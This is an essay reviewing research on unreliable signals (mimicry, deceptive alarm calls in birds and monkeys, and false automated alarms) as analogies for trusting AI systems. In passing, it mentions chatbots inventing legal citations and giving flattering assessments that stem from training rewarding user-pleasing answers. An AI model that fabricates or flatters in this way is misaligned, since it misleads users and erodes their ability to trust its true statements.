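Experiments with other animals have given less clear results. In the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio polytes*, only some females resemble a toxic species, the common rose butterfly. Earlier work suggested that the resemblance helps. One researcher found beak marks on 28–29% of the toxic butterflies and of the females that resemble them, but on 53% of the females that don't.

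*Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* (Palmer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with wild birds in Singapore. The researchers first put out 1,792 paper butterflies with plasticine bodies, divided equally among toxic butterflies, mimetic females, non-mimetic females and males. Birds attacked only 1.9% of those recovered: 13 of the toxic type, 9 non-mimetic females, 6 mimetic females and 4 males. Attacks were most frequent on the toxic type, as one would expect if mimics had ruined its signal, but the differences were not statistically significant and, with so few attacks, could easily have arisen by chance.

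The motionless replicas may have been hard for birds to notice. In a second trial, the researchers gave 120 replicas live mealworms as bodies and mounted them on wire springs so that they moved in the wind. Birds attacked 24 of the 60 mimetic females and 34 of the 60 non-mimetic ones. The mimics did better at all four sites, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

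Two of those four sites had no known population of the toxic species. At these sites birds attacked 13 of 30 mimics and 17 of 30 non-mimics, compared with 11 and 17 at the other two. The mimics' advantage was slightly smaller where the toxic species was not known to live, as theory predicts, but the difference was only two butterflies. In the Singapore forests, *Papilio polytes* outnumbers the toxic species by between 10 and 17 to one. Only some of the females are mimics, so the share of false signals is lower than those ratios suggest, but they may still be the majority. The second trial is therefore weak evidence that a mostly false signal can keep some of its effect. Palmer and colleagues did not include any replicas of the toxic species, so the trial can't show whether the false signals harm it.

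### Ratio or number

*Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida, 2008) poses a more basic challenge to the idea that mimics harm the species they copy. The paper simulates a predator that keeps a running estimate, from 0 to 1, of how good a meal the signal indicates. A defended animal is worth 0.2 and a palatable mimic 0.8. Each meal moves the estimate towards the value of the animal just eaten, and forgetting slowly moves it back up towards 1. The predator attacks only when its estimate is at least as high as the value of the other prey available.

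Suppose, as in the simulation's standard settings, that each meal moves the estimate halfway and that forgetting closes 2% of the remaining gap in each period. Other prey is plentiful and worth 0.8. When a predator with an estimate of 0.8 eats a defended animal, the estimate drops to 0.5 and takes about 45 periods to recover. If the predator meets a defended animal in one period out of five, it leaves about nine alone during this time and then attacks the next, so each defended animal it meets has a one in ten chance of being attacked.

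Adding mimics makes almost no difference. Once the predator is willing to attack again, it may eat several mimics before it finds a defended animal. But a mimic is no better than the predator's other food, so the estimate stays close to 0.8, and the next defended animal brings it down to 0.5 as before. Doubling the number of defended animals, by contrast, would reduce the risk to each to about one in 19, because the predator would leave about 18 alone for each one it attacked.

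Now suppose other prey is so scarce that the predator attacks whenever its estimate reaches 0.5. Without mimics, a defended animal lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.35, which keeps the predator away for about 13 periods. If the predator eats two mimics first, the estimate rises to about 0.73. The defended animal then lowers it only to 0.46, and the predator returns after about 4 periods. In this case, mimics harm the defended species because they are a better meal than the predator could find elsewhere.

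Honma and colleagues simulated 5,000 predators for 1,000 periods under each set of conditions and found the same pattern. The supply of other prey mattered much more than how fast the predators learned. When other prey was abundant, even highly palatable mimics did not harm the defended species, and the number of defended animals affected their risk more than their ratio to mimics did.

Honma and colleagues also argue that the experiments that seemed to show harm were flawed because they kept the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics meant removing defended animals. In a set of ten prey, raising the number of mimics from two to six cuts the number of defended animals from eight to four. Predators then have fewer bad experiences, and that alone could explain why they attack more. When Honma and colleagues ran their simulation this way, the risk to defended animals rose with the share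 of mimics, even in conditions where mimics were otherwise harmless. They also cite a bird experiment that held the number of defended prey constant and supplied plenty of other food, in which adding mimics did not increase attacks on mimics or defended prey.

The simulation assumes that the mimic looks exactly like the defended species and that extra prey does not attract extra predators. In it, predators that forget the danger attack again, soon meet a defended animal, and relearn to avoid it. A predator finds out whether a signal was true by ignoring it, but a chatbot user who has given up on a truthful system would have to start relying on it again to find out.

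Field evidence doesn't fully support either side. Finkbeiner and colleagues studied two tropical butterflies, one probably toxic and the other an edible mimic with slightly different white bands. They recorded 36 adults of the probably toxic species and 22 mimics in Costa Rica, and 84 adults of the probably toxic species and one mimic in Ecuador. At each location they put out 500 paper replicas of each of four types for four days.

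| Type of replica | Attacks in Costa Rica | Attacks in Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Defended species | 30 | 10 |
| Mimic | 56 | 9 |
| Edible species with a different pattern | 52 | 17 |
| Unfamiliar species | 51 | 20 |

Where mimics were common, they had lost their protection, and birds attacked them about as often as ordinary edible butterflies. The defended species was still protected. Birds attacked it three times as often in Costa Rica as in Ecuador, but they attacked everything more often in Costa Rica. They attacked the defended species 58% as often as the edible species in Costa Rica and 59% as often in Ecuador.

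The birds in Costa Rica apparently used the white bands to tell the two species apart. As with the honest system A in the first section, being recognisable protected the defended butterfly, however many mimics there were. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because it rests on two locations with different bird communities and on only 19 attacks on the two key types in Ecuador, and nobody had tested the adult butterflies for toxins.

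Finkbeiner and colleagues take their results as evidence that the ratio of mimics to the animals they copy matters to mimics, but an earlier study suggests that it may matter less than they think. *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic* (Ries and Mullen, 2008) analysed 29 years of butterfly counts from across North America. The mimetic form of one butterfly persisted even where the toxic species it copies was rare and outnumbered by the mimic, but a non-mimetic form replaced it almost exactly at the edge of the toxic species' range. This is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of the ratio. It also seems to conflict with the claim that protection depends on large numbers of defended animals, since a few seem to have been enough. However, the counts record where each form lives, not how often birds attack it.

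*Testing the adaptive hypothesis of Batesian mimicry among hybridizing North American admiral butterflies* (Kristiansen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that used 4,000 replicas and tracked marked live butterflies. Mimics survived longer where the defended species was abundant and lost their protection outside its range. Contrary to theory, the defended species was still protected there, even though local birds should have had no experience of it.

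The clearest signs of harm come from laboratory experiments. In *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, captive birds first learned that ants were unpalatable and then met edible spiders that resembled them. By the second day, birds that had seen only ants of uniform colour had become more inclined to attack ants. Birds that had seen ants of varied colours instead became less cautious about spiders that didn't look like ants. *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* found that lizards ate more of the defended ants when these were close to mimics. But the lizards had gone ten days without food, and Honma and colleagues would expect this behaviour from hungry predators in particular.

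These studies support a narrower claim than the standard theory. Mimics can make predators attack defended animals more often, but mainly when predators have little else to eat or cannot tell the two apart. In the field, the loss of protection is clearer for mimics than for the defended species.

### Birds that taste before they eat

Predators can also respond to an unreliable signal by checking the prey. A study by He and colleagues examined this in six parks in Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto, Japan. For four days, they set out plain mealworms on blue squares so that birds would learn where to look. On each of the next four days, the birds in each park could choose between 100 mealworms on a colour that was always safe and 100 on a second colour, where mealworms could contain quinine, which is bitter. The quinine-free mealworms on the second colour were the mimics, and their share ranged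 from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

After two hours, the researchers collected the mealworms and counted those that a bird had bitten and left. On the unreliable colour, birds had done this to 11% of the mealworms in Nanning and 14% in Kyoto, compared with about 1% and 5.5% on the safe colour. The birds therefore checked mostly the mealworms whose colour was unreliable. The peak in rejections at middling shares of mimics, mentioned earlier, came at 40% and 60%. When mimics were very rare or very common, the birds could predict what they would get and would have learned little from a taste.

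Birds in Nanning bit and then rejected 35% of the prey they attacked, compared with only 16% in Kyoto. In Nanning, this proportion fell steadily as mimics became more common, as one would expect if birds were tasting each mealworm and dropping the bitter ones. Birds in Kyoto attacked almost everything, even when most of the prey was bitter. He and colleagues suggest that Kyoto's colder, shorter winter days left the birds too hungry to be choosy.

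Each city had only one park for each proportion of mimics, so differences between parks could explain part of the pattern, although it appeared in both cities. The researchers did not record whether the rejected mealworms were the bitter ones, or how many of them survived. The total number of mealworms on the unreliable colour was also fixed, so more mimics always meant fewer bitter ones, the same confound that Honma and colleagues identified in earlier work.

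Still, tasting lets birds use a signal that they can no longer trust by itself, and it protects honest signallers better than ignoring the signal would. He and colleagues point to earlier studies in which prey often survived a taste, and in which birds attacked defended prey less forcefully. But part of the burden of the check falls on the defended animal, which may be injured even if the bird lets it go, whereas a programmer who tests an AI system's diagnosis bears the whole burden.

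### How the danger of a mistake sets tolerance

A fox can't safely taste a coral snake the way a bird can taste a bitter mealworm. The break-even rule implies that a predator should tolerate more mimics when attacking a defended animal would harm it more, or when a meal would benefit it less.

Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009) put out snake replicas with patterns partway between plain camouflage and a coral snake's rings. Predators attacked these poor copies more often than either full mimics or camouflaged replicas where coral snakes were rare, but not where they were abundant. Even a rough resemblance gave some protection where predators were likely enough to meet a deadly snake. Pfennig and Mullen also describe young striated herons that avoided venomous sea snakes without having learned to, even though the herons came from populations that never encounter these snakes.

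The same animal can also be more dangerous to some predators than to others. Some birds of prey can kill venomous snakes safely. In a field study that Kikuchi and colleagues cite, vipers with a warning pattern suffered more attacks where such birds were abundant. Hunger also matters because it makes each meal more valuable, which may be why the birds in Kyoto ate so much bitter prey.

None of these experiments varied the danger while keeping everything else the same, and danger is not the only thing that affects how well mimicry protects. Brower's mimics still had some protection when they made up 60% of the prey, even though the penalty for a mistake was only a bad taste. The Costa Rican butterflies had lost their protection at 38% of the prey, probably because birds could tell the mimics from the species they resembled.

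High stakes have the opposite effect on much AI testimony, because such testimony prompts people to act, while a warning colour prompts a predator to hold back. When a chatbot recommends a drug dose, the more harm a wrong dose would do, the fewer false answers the user can tolerate before ignoring the true ones too. The comparison with venomous animals applies directly only when an AI system warns people, for example that a message is a scam or that two medicines are dangerous together.

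## False alarm calls among birds, monkeys and ground squirrels

Alarm calls are closer to AI testimony than warning colours are, because the same source produces true and false messages. A kingsnake's rings are a false signal every time a predator sees them, but an animal that gives alarm calls can warn of a real hawk in the morning and a non-existent one in the afternoon, and its neighbours can learn from both. A listener that catches a false call has to decide how widely to apply the lesson, since it could stop responding to that type of call, to that caller, or to a whole class of callers.

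### A lookout that steals

The fork-tailed drongo, a black songbird, spends over a quarter of its time following other animals as they look for food. In the Kalahari Desert, these include meerkats and a bird called the southern pied babbler. When a drongo sees a predator coming, it gives an alarm call and the others run for cover. When one of them finds food worth stealing, the drongo may give an alarm call with no predator in sight and take the food the animal abandons.

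In *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) report watching 64 drongos for 847.5 hours, during which the birds made 688 attempts to steal food. Each drongo had between 9 and 32 types of alarm call, 17 on average. Across the population, false alarms included 51 types of call, of which six were the drongos' own and 45 were copies of other species' alarms, including those of the animals they rob. Drongos used only copied calls in 42% of false alarms and combined copies with their own calls in another 27%.

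Theft provides 23% of the drongos' food by weight. Morell (2014), in *African Bird Shouts False Alarms to Deceive and Steal, Study Shows*, credits all of this to false alarms, but drongos also rob other animals by force. In an earlier study by Flower, about half the thefts from babblers and meerkats involved a false alarm, according to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*. If both methods bring in equally large items, false alarms supply about 12% of a drongo's food. The true figure may be lower, because drongos used false alarms most often to take small, low-value items from species larger than themselves, according to the University of Cape Town.

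### Why the victims keep running

Babblers run from a drongo's alarm just as they run from another babbler's. When a drongo is on watch, they spend less time looking out for predators and find more food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes drongos' false alarms as something babblers must tolerate in return for better protection.

By the break-even rule, if escaping a predator is worth 20 times what a babbler loses by dropping a larva, the babbler should flee as long as there are fewer than 20 false alarms for each true one. Each true alarm therefore lets a drongo steal more food, and babblers would soon stop responding to a drongo that never gave one.

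This average leaves out a clue that babblers could use. Drongos give false alarms when there is food to steal, so an alarm is more likely to be true when a babbler has found no food. A babbler that was sceptical only while holding food would lose fewer meals and still get most of the benefit of the warnings, but a real predator could catch it while it was eating. The experiments can't show whether babblers make this distinction, because the researchers gave every bird food before playing it a call.

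### Changing the call

In one of these experiments, Flower and colleagues played four drongo calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 20 babblers and timed how long the bird took to resume feeding after each call. The calls were a territorial call, the drongo's own alarm, and its copies of a starling's alarm and a babbler's alarm. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after either copied alarm than after the drongo's own. The copied babbler alarm delayed them no longer than the copied starling alarm.

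The other experiment tested whether babblers respond less to repeated alarms. Each of 22 babblers heard four sets of three alarms, with 20 minutes between calls and three days between sets. In two sets, all three calls were the same type, either the drongo's own alarm or its copy of a starling's. In the other two, the third call switched from one type to the other. Babblers responded for less time when they heard the same type three times in succession, but not when the third call was different. This was true whichever type came first, so even the drongo's own alarm was effective again after two copied starling alarms.

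Wild drongos also vary their calls. The researchers saw 42 drongos make 151 repeated attempts to steal from the same target, and the birds changed their call in 74% of these attempts, including some that followed a success. Drongos were more likely to change their call after a failure, and those that did then stole food more often than those that repeated the call.

The evidence for these last two patterns is fairly weak. Both were only just statistically significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.045), and the comparison of success rates rests on 60 attempts. The drongos also chose when to change, so they may have done it when their chances were better for some other reason. The playback experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose the calls, and it supports the same explanation.

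Flower told Morell that he doubts the drongos change calls intentionally and thinks they just adjust to how their targets respond. An AI system wouldn't need that feedback to vary its falsehoods, because a language model composes a new answer each time. A user who catches it inventing a legal citation learns little about how to spot a flattering assessment of their business plan.

The babblers became wary of only one type of call, so they still responded to a drongo's other calls, whether true or false. Varying the calls therefore let the thefts continue, but it also preserved most of the warnings. Starlings may be the honest callers most at risk of being ignored, because a babbler that has learned to disregard copied starling alarms might also disregard real ones, much as predators can attack a defended species that has many mimics. Flower and colleagues did not test this, because all the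 calls they played came from drongos.

Flower and colleagues point out that even if a drongo varies its calls, its victims may eventually get used to all of them. They compare this variation to the way malaria parasites keep changing their surface proteins, which helps the parasites evade the immune system.

### Distrust by subject

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. A leopard alarm sends them into the trees, while an eagle alarm makes them look up or run into bushes. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes playback experiments, first published in 1988, that tested how far a monkey's distrust of one call extends to others. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played a monkey another individual's leopard alarm when no leopard was nearby, and the listener soon stopped responding. They then played the same individual's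 eagle alarm, and the listener responded as strongly as if another monkey had seen an eagle.

Distrust did spread between calls with similar meanings. When female vervets see a neighbouring group encroaching on their range, they often give a long trill called a "wrr". If the encounter turns aggressive, they often give a "chutter". Monkeys that had stopped responding to one individual's wrr also responded weakly to that individual's chutter.

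An animal may stop responding to any sound it hears too often, even if it doesn't regard the caller as unreliable. But Seyfarth and Cheney (2003), in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, explain that the method can distinguish boredom with a sound from a broader judgement. The wrr and the chutter sound different, so if the monkeys had only become used to the sound of the wrr, they should have responded fully to the chutter.

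Distrusting a caller only on the subject it got wrong is sensible if its mistakes cluster by subject. A monkey that confuses something harmless with a leopard may still be good at spotting eagles, and ignoring a true eagle alarm could be fatal. A chatbot user who catches a mistake about tax law but still trusts the system about chemistry follows the same rule. The rule works less well when falsehoods on different subjects have a common cause, such as training that rewards whatever pleases the user.

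Adult vervets also check infants' alarms before repeating them. Infants often give eagle alarms for harmless birds such as pigeons, and nearby adults typically look up but rarely call themselves. When an infant spots a real predator first, adults often look up and then call too. Looking up takes little effort, so adults can keep using infants' alarms without passing on all their errors.

### Distrust by caller

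Richardson's ground squirrels live in colonies, and any squirrel that sees a badger or coyote gives an alarm call. James Hare of the University of Manitoba had found that he could prompt this call by tossing his hat towards a young squirrel. Milius's *When ground squirrels cry badger* describes how Hare and Brent Atkins recorded several of these calls. To create one reliable caller and one unreliable one, they played one squirrel's calls while wheeling a stuffed badger towards the colony, and another squirrel's calls with no badger.

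By the tenth false alarm from the unreliable caller, the squirrels no longer became vigilant the way they do when a threat is real. But they still responded intensely to the reliable caller, whose calls they had heard with the badger, even after the researchers stopped presenting the badger.

In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019) used a similar design with wild Australian magpies and reported how quickly the birds' responses changed. In each of eight groups, one bird heard eight alarms from one group member while a rubber snake moved through the grass nearby, and eight from another member with no snake in view. The table shows the share of time the listeners spent on the lookout after a call.

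| Caller | After the first call | After the eighth call |
|---|---|---|
| Called with the snake in view | 71.6% | 56.1% |
| Called with no snake in view | 59.4% | 9.1% |

Seeing a snake would keep any magpie alert, so the eighth-call figures alone don't show that the listeners trusted one caller more. The researchers therefore waited ten minutes, then played one more alarm from each caller with no snake in view. The magpies still responded more to the caller whose earlier alarms had come with a snake.

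The experiment tested only eight listeners, and tested their memory over only ten minutes. The researchers also used a single recording for each caller in each playback, so the birds may have learned to ignore a particular sound rather than a particular magpie. Silvestri and colleagues nevertheless group their result with the vervet and ground squirrel experiments, in which they say listeners linked a caller's identity to its past record.

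### Callers with no record

A listener can't judge strangers by their past calls. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) examines this problem in Siberian jays in northern Sweden, which live in small groups and defend a shared territory. Neighbours sometimes intrude and give a hawk alarm when no hawk is present, to get at food. The researchers observed such false calls about every fifth day, whereas jays encountered a perched hawk only about once in 8.5 months.

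That is roughly 50 false calls for every hawk. By the same arithmetic as for the babblers, a jay benefits from fleeing at a neighbour's call only if avoiding a hawk is worth more than 50 times what the jay loses by leaving its food. Hawks are the main cause of death among these jays, so the calls may still be worth heeding even at this ratio.

Cunha and Griesser played hawk alarms to breeding jays that were feeding alone. When the caller had once lived in the listener's group, the listener left after an average of 0.3 seconds and stayed away for more than seven minutes. When the caller was a stranger, the same birds took 9 seconds to leave and came back after about three minutes. In a second experiment with other pairs of birds, jays left 20 seconds after a neighbour's alarm and 15 seconds after a stranger's, which was not a statistically significant difference. Jays that heard no alarm fed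 for about 45 seconds before leaving, so the jays discounted alarms from neighbours and strangers but did not ignore them completely.

The strangers lived at least 6 km away and had never been able to deceive the listeners, yet the jays treated them much like the neighbours. An honest stranger's warning therefore does less good than it could. The experiment doesn't show whether the jays had learned this distrust from dishonest neighbours or distrusted all outsiders from the start. In either case, recognising individuals helped the jays keep believing callers with a good record, but did little for callers with no record. The former group members had not met their listeners for two to five years, so a good record could still have an effect years later.

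How much the jays discounted a stranger's alarm also depended on which birds were with them. In an earlier experiment, breeding jays that were feeding with juveniles left at once when they heard a stranger's alarm. Cunha and Griesser suggest that young jays learn what the call means by watching adults respond, which would give the adults a reason to respond even to callers they doubt.

Unlike some other studies, *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) found no direct evidence that listeners use any strategy to counter false alarms. The researchers filmed a free-ranging band in China and found that the monkeys, especially adult females, used false alarms to get food. The other monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition for food was high, which is presumably when false alarms are most rewarding.

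Remembering which drongo gave a false alarm could be a strong defence against being fooled again. If babblers fell for each type of call twice before ignoring it, a drongo with the average repertoire of 17 calls could fool them 34 times. If they instead ignored any drongo that had fooled them twice, whatever calls it used, it could fool them only twice. Flower and colleagues note that species able to recognise individuals could do this, and that drongos might then evolve ways to disguise their identity.

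If the babblers ignored that drongo, they would lose its true warnings along with its false ones, but they could keep listening to other drongos that stole less. A chatbot user can do the same when a statement is labelled with the system that produced it, provided the user doesn't distrust all the other systems because of one system's falsehoods.

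## Automated alarms and forecasts that are often wrong

Like the ground squirrels and magpies, people who work with automated alarms have to decide whether to keep responding to a source that is sometimes wrong. Psychologists have studied pilots, plant operators and air traffic controllers in this position for decades, and have often recorded what people did as well as what they said. The machines in these studies make errors but don't deceive anyone, so the studies can't show how people fare against a source that adapts to their checks. But they provide the best behavioural evidence on how people treat true messages from a machine they know is sometimes wrong.

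### Responding to alarms and relaxing in silence

A smoke detector conveys a message even when it is silent, because the household takes silence to mean there is no fire. An alarm system therefore has two honest shares, the fraction of its alarms that are true and the fraction of its silences that are true. False alarms lower the first, and misses lower the second. Researchers call responding to an alarm *compliance* and often keep the word *reliance* for relaxing when the alarm is silent, although both are reliance in the wider sense of acting on a message.

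Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly simulated missions while watching gauges for faults. One group had an aid that gave false alarms and another had an aid that missed faults, and both aids were right 67% of the time. False alarms mainly made participants worse at monitoring the gauges. Misses mainly harmed their performance on the other tasks, presumably because participants who no longer trusted the aid to catch every fault spent more time watching the gauges.

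In a later experiment by Dixon and colleagues (2007), however, false alarms made people less willing both to respond and to relax, while misses only made them less willing to relax. People whose aid gave false alarms also did worse at a separate tracking task than people with no aid. False alarms may do more damage because they are hard to overlook, whereas people discover a miss only by finding the fault some other way.

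Other evidence seems to show that misses matter more, though it may have a simpler explanation. Gérard and Manzey (2010) put people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. When the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%, participants followed alarms without checking about 25% less often. When the share of true silences fell from 98% to 93%, the effect on how often they relaxed when the alarm was silent was similar. The false share roughly tripled in both cases, from 10% to 30% for alarms and from 2% to 7% for silences, and participants may simply have noticed how much more often each kind of message was wrong.

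Manzey and colleagues (2014) used a similar plant to test how people respond to alarms they can check. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check, most either followed at least nine in ten alarms or ignored at least nine in ten. Ignoring that many, known as the *cry wolf effect*, occurred only when half or fewer of the alarms were true. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms when their other work became more demanding. Busy people may therefore treat an alarm as uncheckable even when they could check it.

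### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how unreliable an aid has to be before it is worse than none. They took 35 data points from published experiments, each comparing people who had an imperfect diagnostic aid with people who did the same task without one. The benefit of the aid shrank as its reliability fell, and disappeared at a reliability of about 70%. Reliability here means the fraction of the aid's alarms and silences, counted together, that are correct. Differences in reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the results.

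The estimate is less precise than its frequent use suggests. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) re-estimated the crossover for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies and a different method. They got 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They also found no statistically reliable link between performance and the share of alarms that were true.

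The 70% figure also measures something different from the break-even share. If people ignored every message below the break-even share, and ignoring them took no effort, they would never do worse with an aid than without one. Below the 70% crossover they did worse, so they must have kept following bad advice or given it too much attention. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The crossover is therefore partly evidence of too much reliance, which is the opposite of what the comparison with mimicry predicts.

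The limit could not be the same percentage for every alarm, because the stakes differ. Suppose an alarm monitors a machine through 1,000 shifts, 10 of which have a fault. The operator responds to every alarm and does nothing otherwise. Each response to a false alarm loses 1 unit, and each missed fault loses either 3 units or 100.

| Alarm | Overall reliability | Alarms that are true | Total loss if a missed fault loses 3 | Total loss if a missed fault loses 100 |
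|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | 30 | 1,000 |
| Sounds 12 times, catches 6 faults | 99% | 50% | 18 | 406 |
| Sounds 45 times, catches 9 faults | 96.3% | 20% | 39 | 136 |
| Sounds 410 times, catches all 10 faults | 60% | 2.4% | 400 | 400 |

When a missed fault loses 3 units, answering alarms reduces the total loss only if more than 25% of them are true. The alarm system that is right 96.3% of the time falls short of that, so it is worse than no alarm, and the operator should ignore its 45 alarms. If a missed fault loses 100 units, the threshold drops to about 1%. The operator should then answer all 410 alarms from even the system that is right 60% of the time, because doing so prevents more than half of the loss.

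Overall reliability also depends on how many uneventful cases the analyst counts. Rein and colleagues assessed Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead when two aircraft will come too close. For the same warnings, the software's reliability was above their confidence interval if they counted a large set of the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval if they counted none of them.

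The experiments that Wickens and Dixon selected are also limited because everyone in them could see the raw data. An aid had to improve on what people could do alone, which is a harder test than a chatbot faces when its user knows little about the subject.

### One faulty gauge among several

Cockpits and control rooms have many alarms, so a faulty one could make operators rely less on the others. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested this with 36 people who flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants formed one overall impression of both aids rather than judging each separately, as the pooling account predicts. Their fuller 2010 version used aids that were right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time.

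With only two gauges, the faulty aid is half of the system. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) therefore used eight gauges, with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were always right. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report on the same design. Errors by the faulty aid lowered reliance on the seven perfect ones. False alarms lowered it more than misses did, and they made people less likely both to respond to an alarm and to relax when there was none.

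If people judged every gauge by the average reliability of the group, one faulty gauge would do little damage to their trust in the others. One gauge at 70% and seven at 100% average 96%, which would still be a good reason to follow all of them. With two gauges, at 75% and 100%, the average is 87.5%. A faulty gauge should therefore do less harm to trust in each accurate one when there are more accurate ones, unless people give its failures extra weight.

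Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report effect sizes, but for stated trust. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the failure. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. Another 120 people did the same for a rental car with a faulty fuel light. After setting aside variation due to other factors, the failure accounted for 37% of the variation in trust in the flight study and 33% in the car study (*partial eta squared*).

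These effects are large by the standards of psychology, but they overstate how far distrust spread to the working devices, because they include the drop in trust in the device that had failed, and the drop varied a great deal from one device to another. Also, no one had to decide whether to switch off an autopilot, and Rice and colleagues point out that what people say may differ from what they would do.

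Lopez, Watkins and Pak measured both in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (2022). Their 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. At first the automation always worked, but then it began to fail 40% of the time in one room. The experiment compared using one voice for the whole house with giving each room an assistant with its own name and voice.

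With a single voice, the failures lowered the students' stated trust in all four rooms' automation, whereas with four voices they lowered it only for the faulty room. In both versions, though, the students used the automation less only in the faulty room.

Lopez and colleagues also describe attempts to stop the spread in other settings. Separate feedback on each device helped people tell the devices apart but did not fully protect the reliable ones. Giving four simulated drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes did not stop it. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) found in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* that information and feedback about four aids improved performance, but participants still largely treated the aids as one. By contrast, in experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, people running a simulated pasteurisation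 plant lost trust in a faulty subsystem but not in the others.

The difference may come from how easily people could trace a failure to its source. The smart home gave feedback after each trial, each room was a separate task, and the students had little else to do. People flying an aircraft while watching a row of similar gauges have less time to keep track of each gauge's failures. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

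### Conflict alerts and tornado warnings

Air traffic controllers have lives at stake and years of experience with the same alarm system, unlike participants in laboratory studies, who protect simulated aircraft and chemical plants. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed 495 alerts that warned controllers of a possible mid-air conflict. Overall, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts also left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres took longer to respond.

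The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities, with a false-alert rate of 47%, and reaches the same conclusion. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic on their screens, so they could spot conflicts without the alert and check whether an alert was true.

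This is good evidence against widespread neglect, but it doesn't rule out some neglect. A modest effect of the false-alert rate would be hard to detect with only five facilities. When the paths of two aircraft were difficult to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but were less inclined to act on its alerts. A cry wolf effect would do the most damage in these cases, because the controllers had less of their own knowledge to fall back on.

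How many alerts count as false depends on the definition. A nuisance alert, for instance, can be technically correct but concern a problem the controller has already dealt with. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) looked at how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, and estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres handling en route traffic were nuisance alerts.

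In a more extreme case from West Africa, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic and found that 313 were false. Most occurred because the system mistook two position signals from one aircraft for two aircraft. Responding to such alerts is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a true one is more than about 157 times as great as the value of the time wasted on a false one. This may well be the case, since a glance at the screen takes very little time. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said that they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and the other 27% said that they just suppressed them.

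Diack and colleagues found no incidents caused by neglected alerts. But only two alerts were true, so there was almost no opportunity for neglect to cause an incident, and the controllers had other, more accurate warnings. The false alerts still took up attention, and 73% of the controllers said these alerts increased their workload.

The evidence on tornado warnings seems different. According to National Weather Service figures, 74% of warnings in one five-year period were false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other factors, they found that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over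 the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

Their explanation is that people who have experienced many false alarms are less likely to take shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in a survey of residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. Residents' estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual figure, and on average they overestimated the warnings' accuracy. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

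Part of the disagreement could come from what each study can detect. Suppose 60% of people take shelter and those who don't are ten times as likely to die. Deaths would then rise by about 12% if the share taking shelter fell to 54%, and by about 29% if it fell to 45%. A survey could easily miss the smaller drop, especially if some people say they took shelter when they didn't. Casualty records reflect the results of what people actually did.

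But casualty records don't show why people died. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing, the time of day tornadoes strike, or other ways that a statistical model captures imperfectly. The survey also casts doubt on the proposed mechanism, since people who don't know their county's false alarm ratio can hardly be reasoning from it. They might still have become less responsive after several unnecessary trips to the basement, even if they couldn't state a percentage. The casualty study therefore gives reason to suspect a real loss, though the survey makes it doubtful that false alarms explain all of it.

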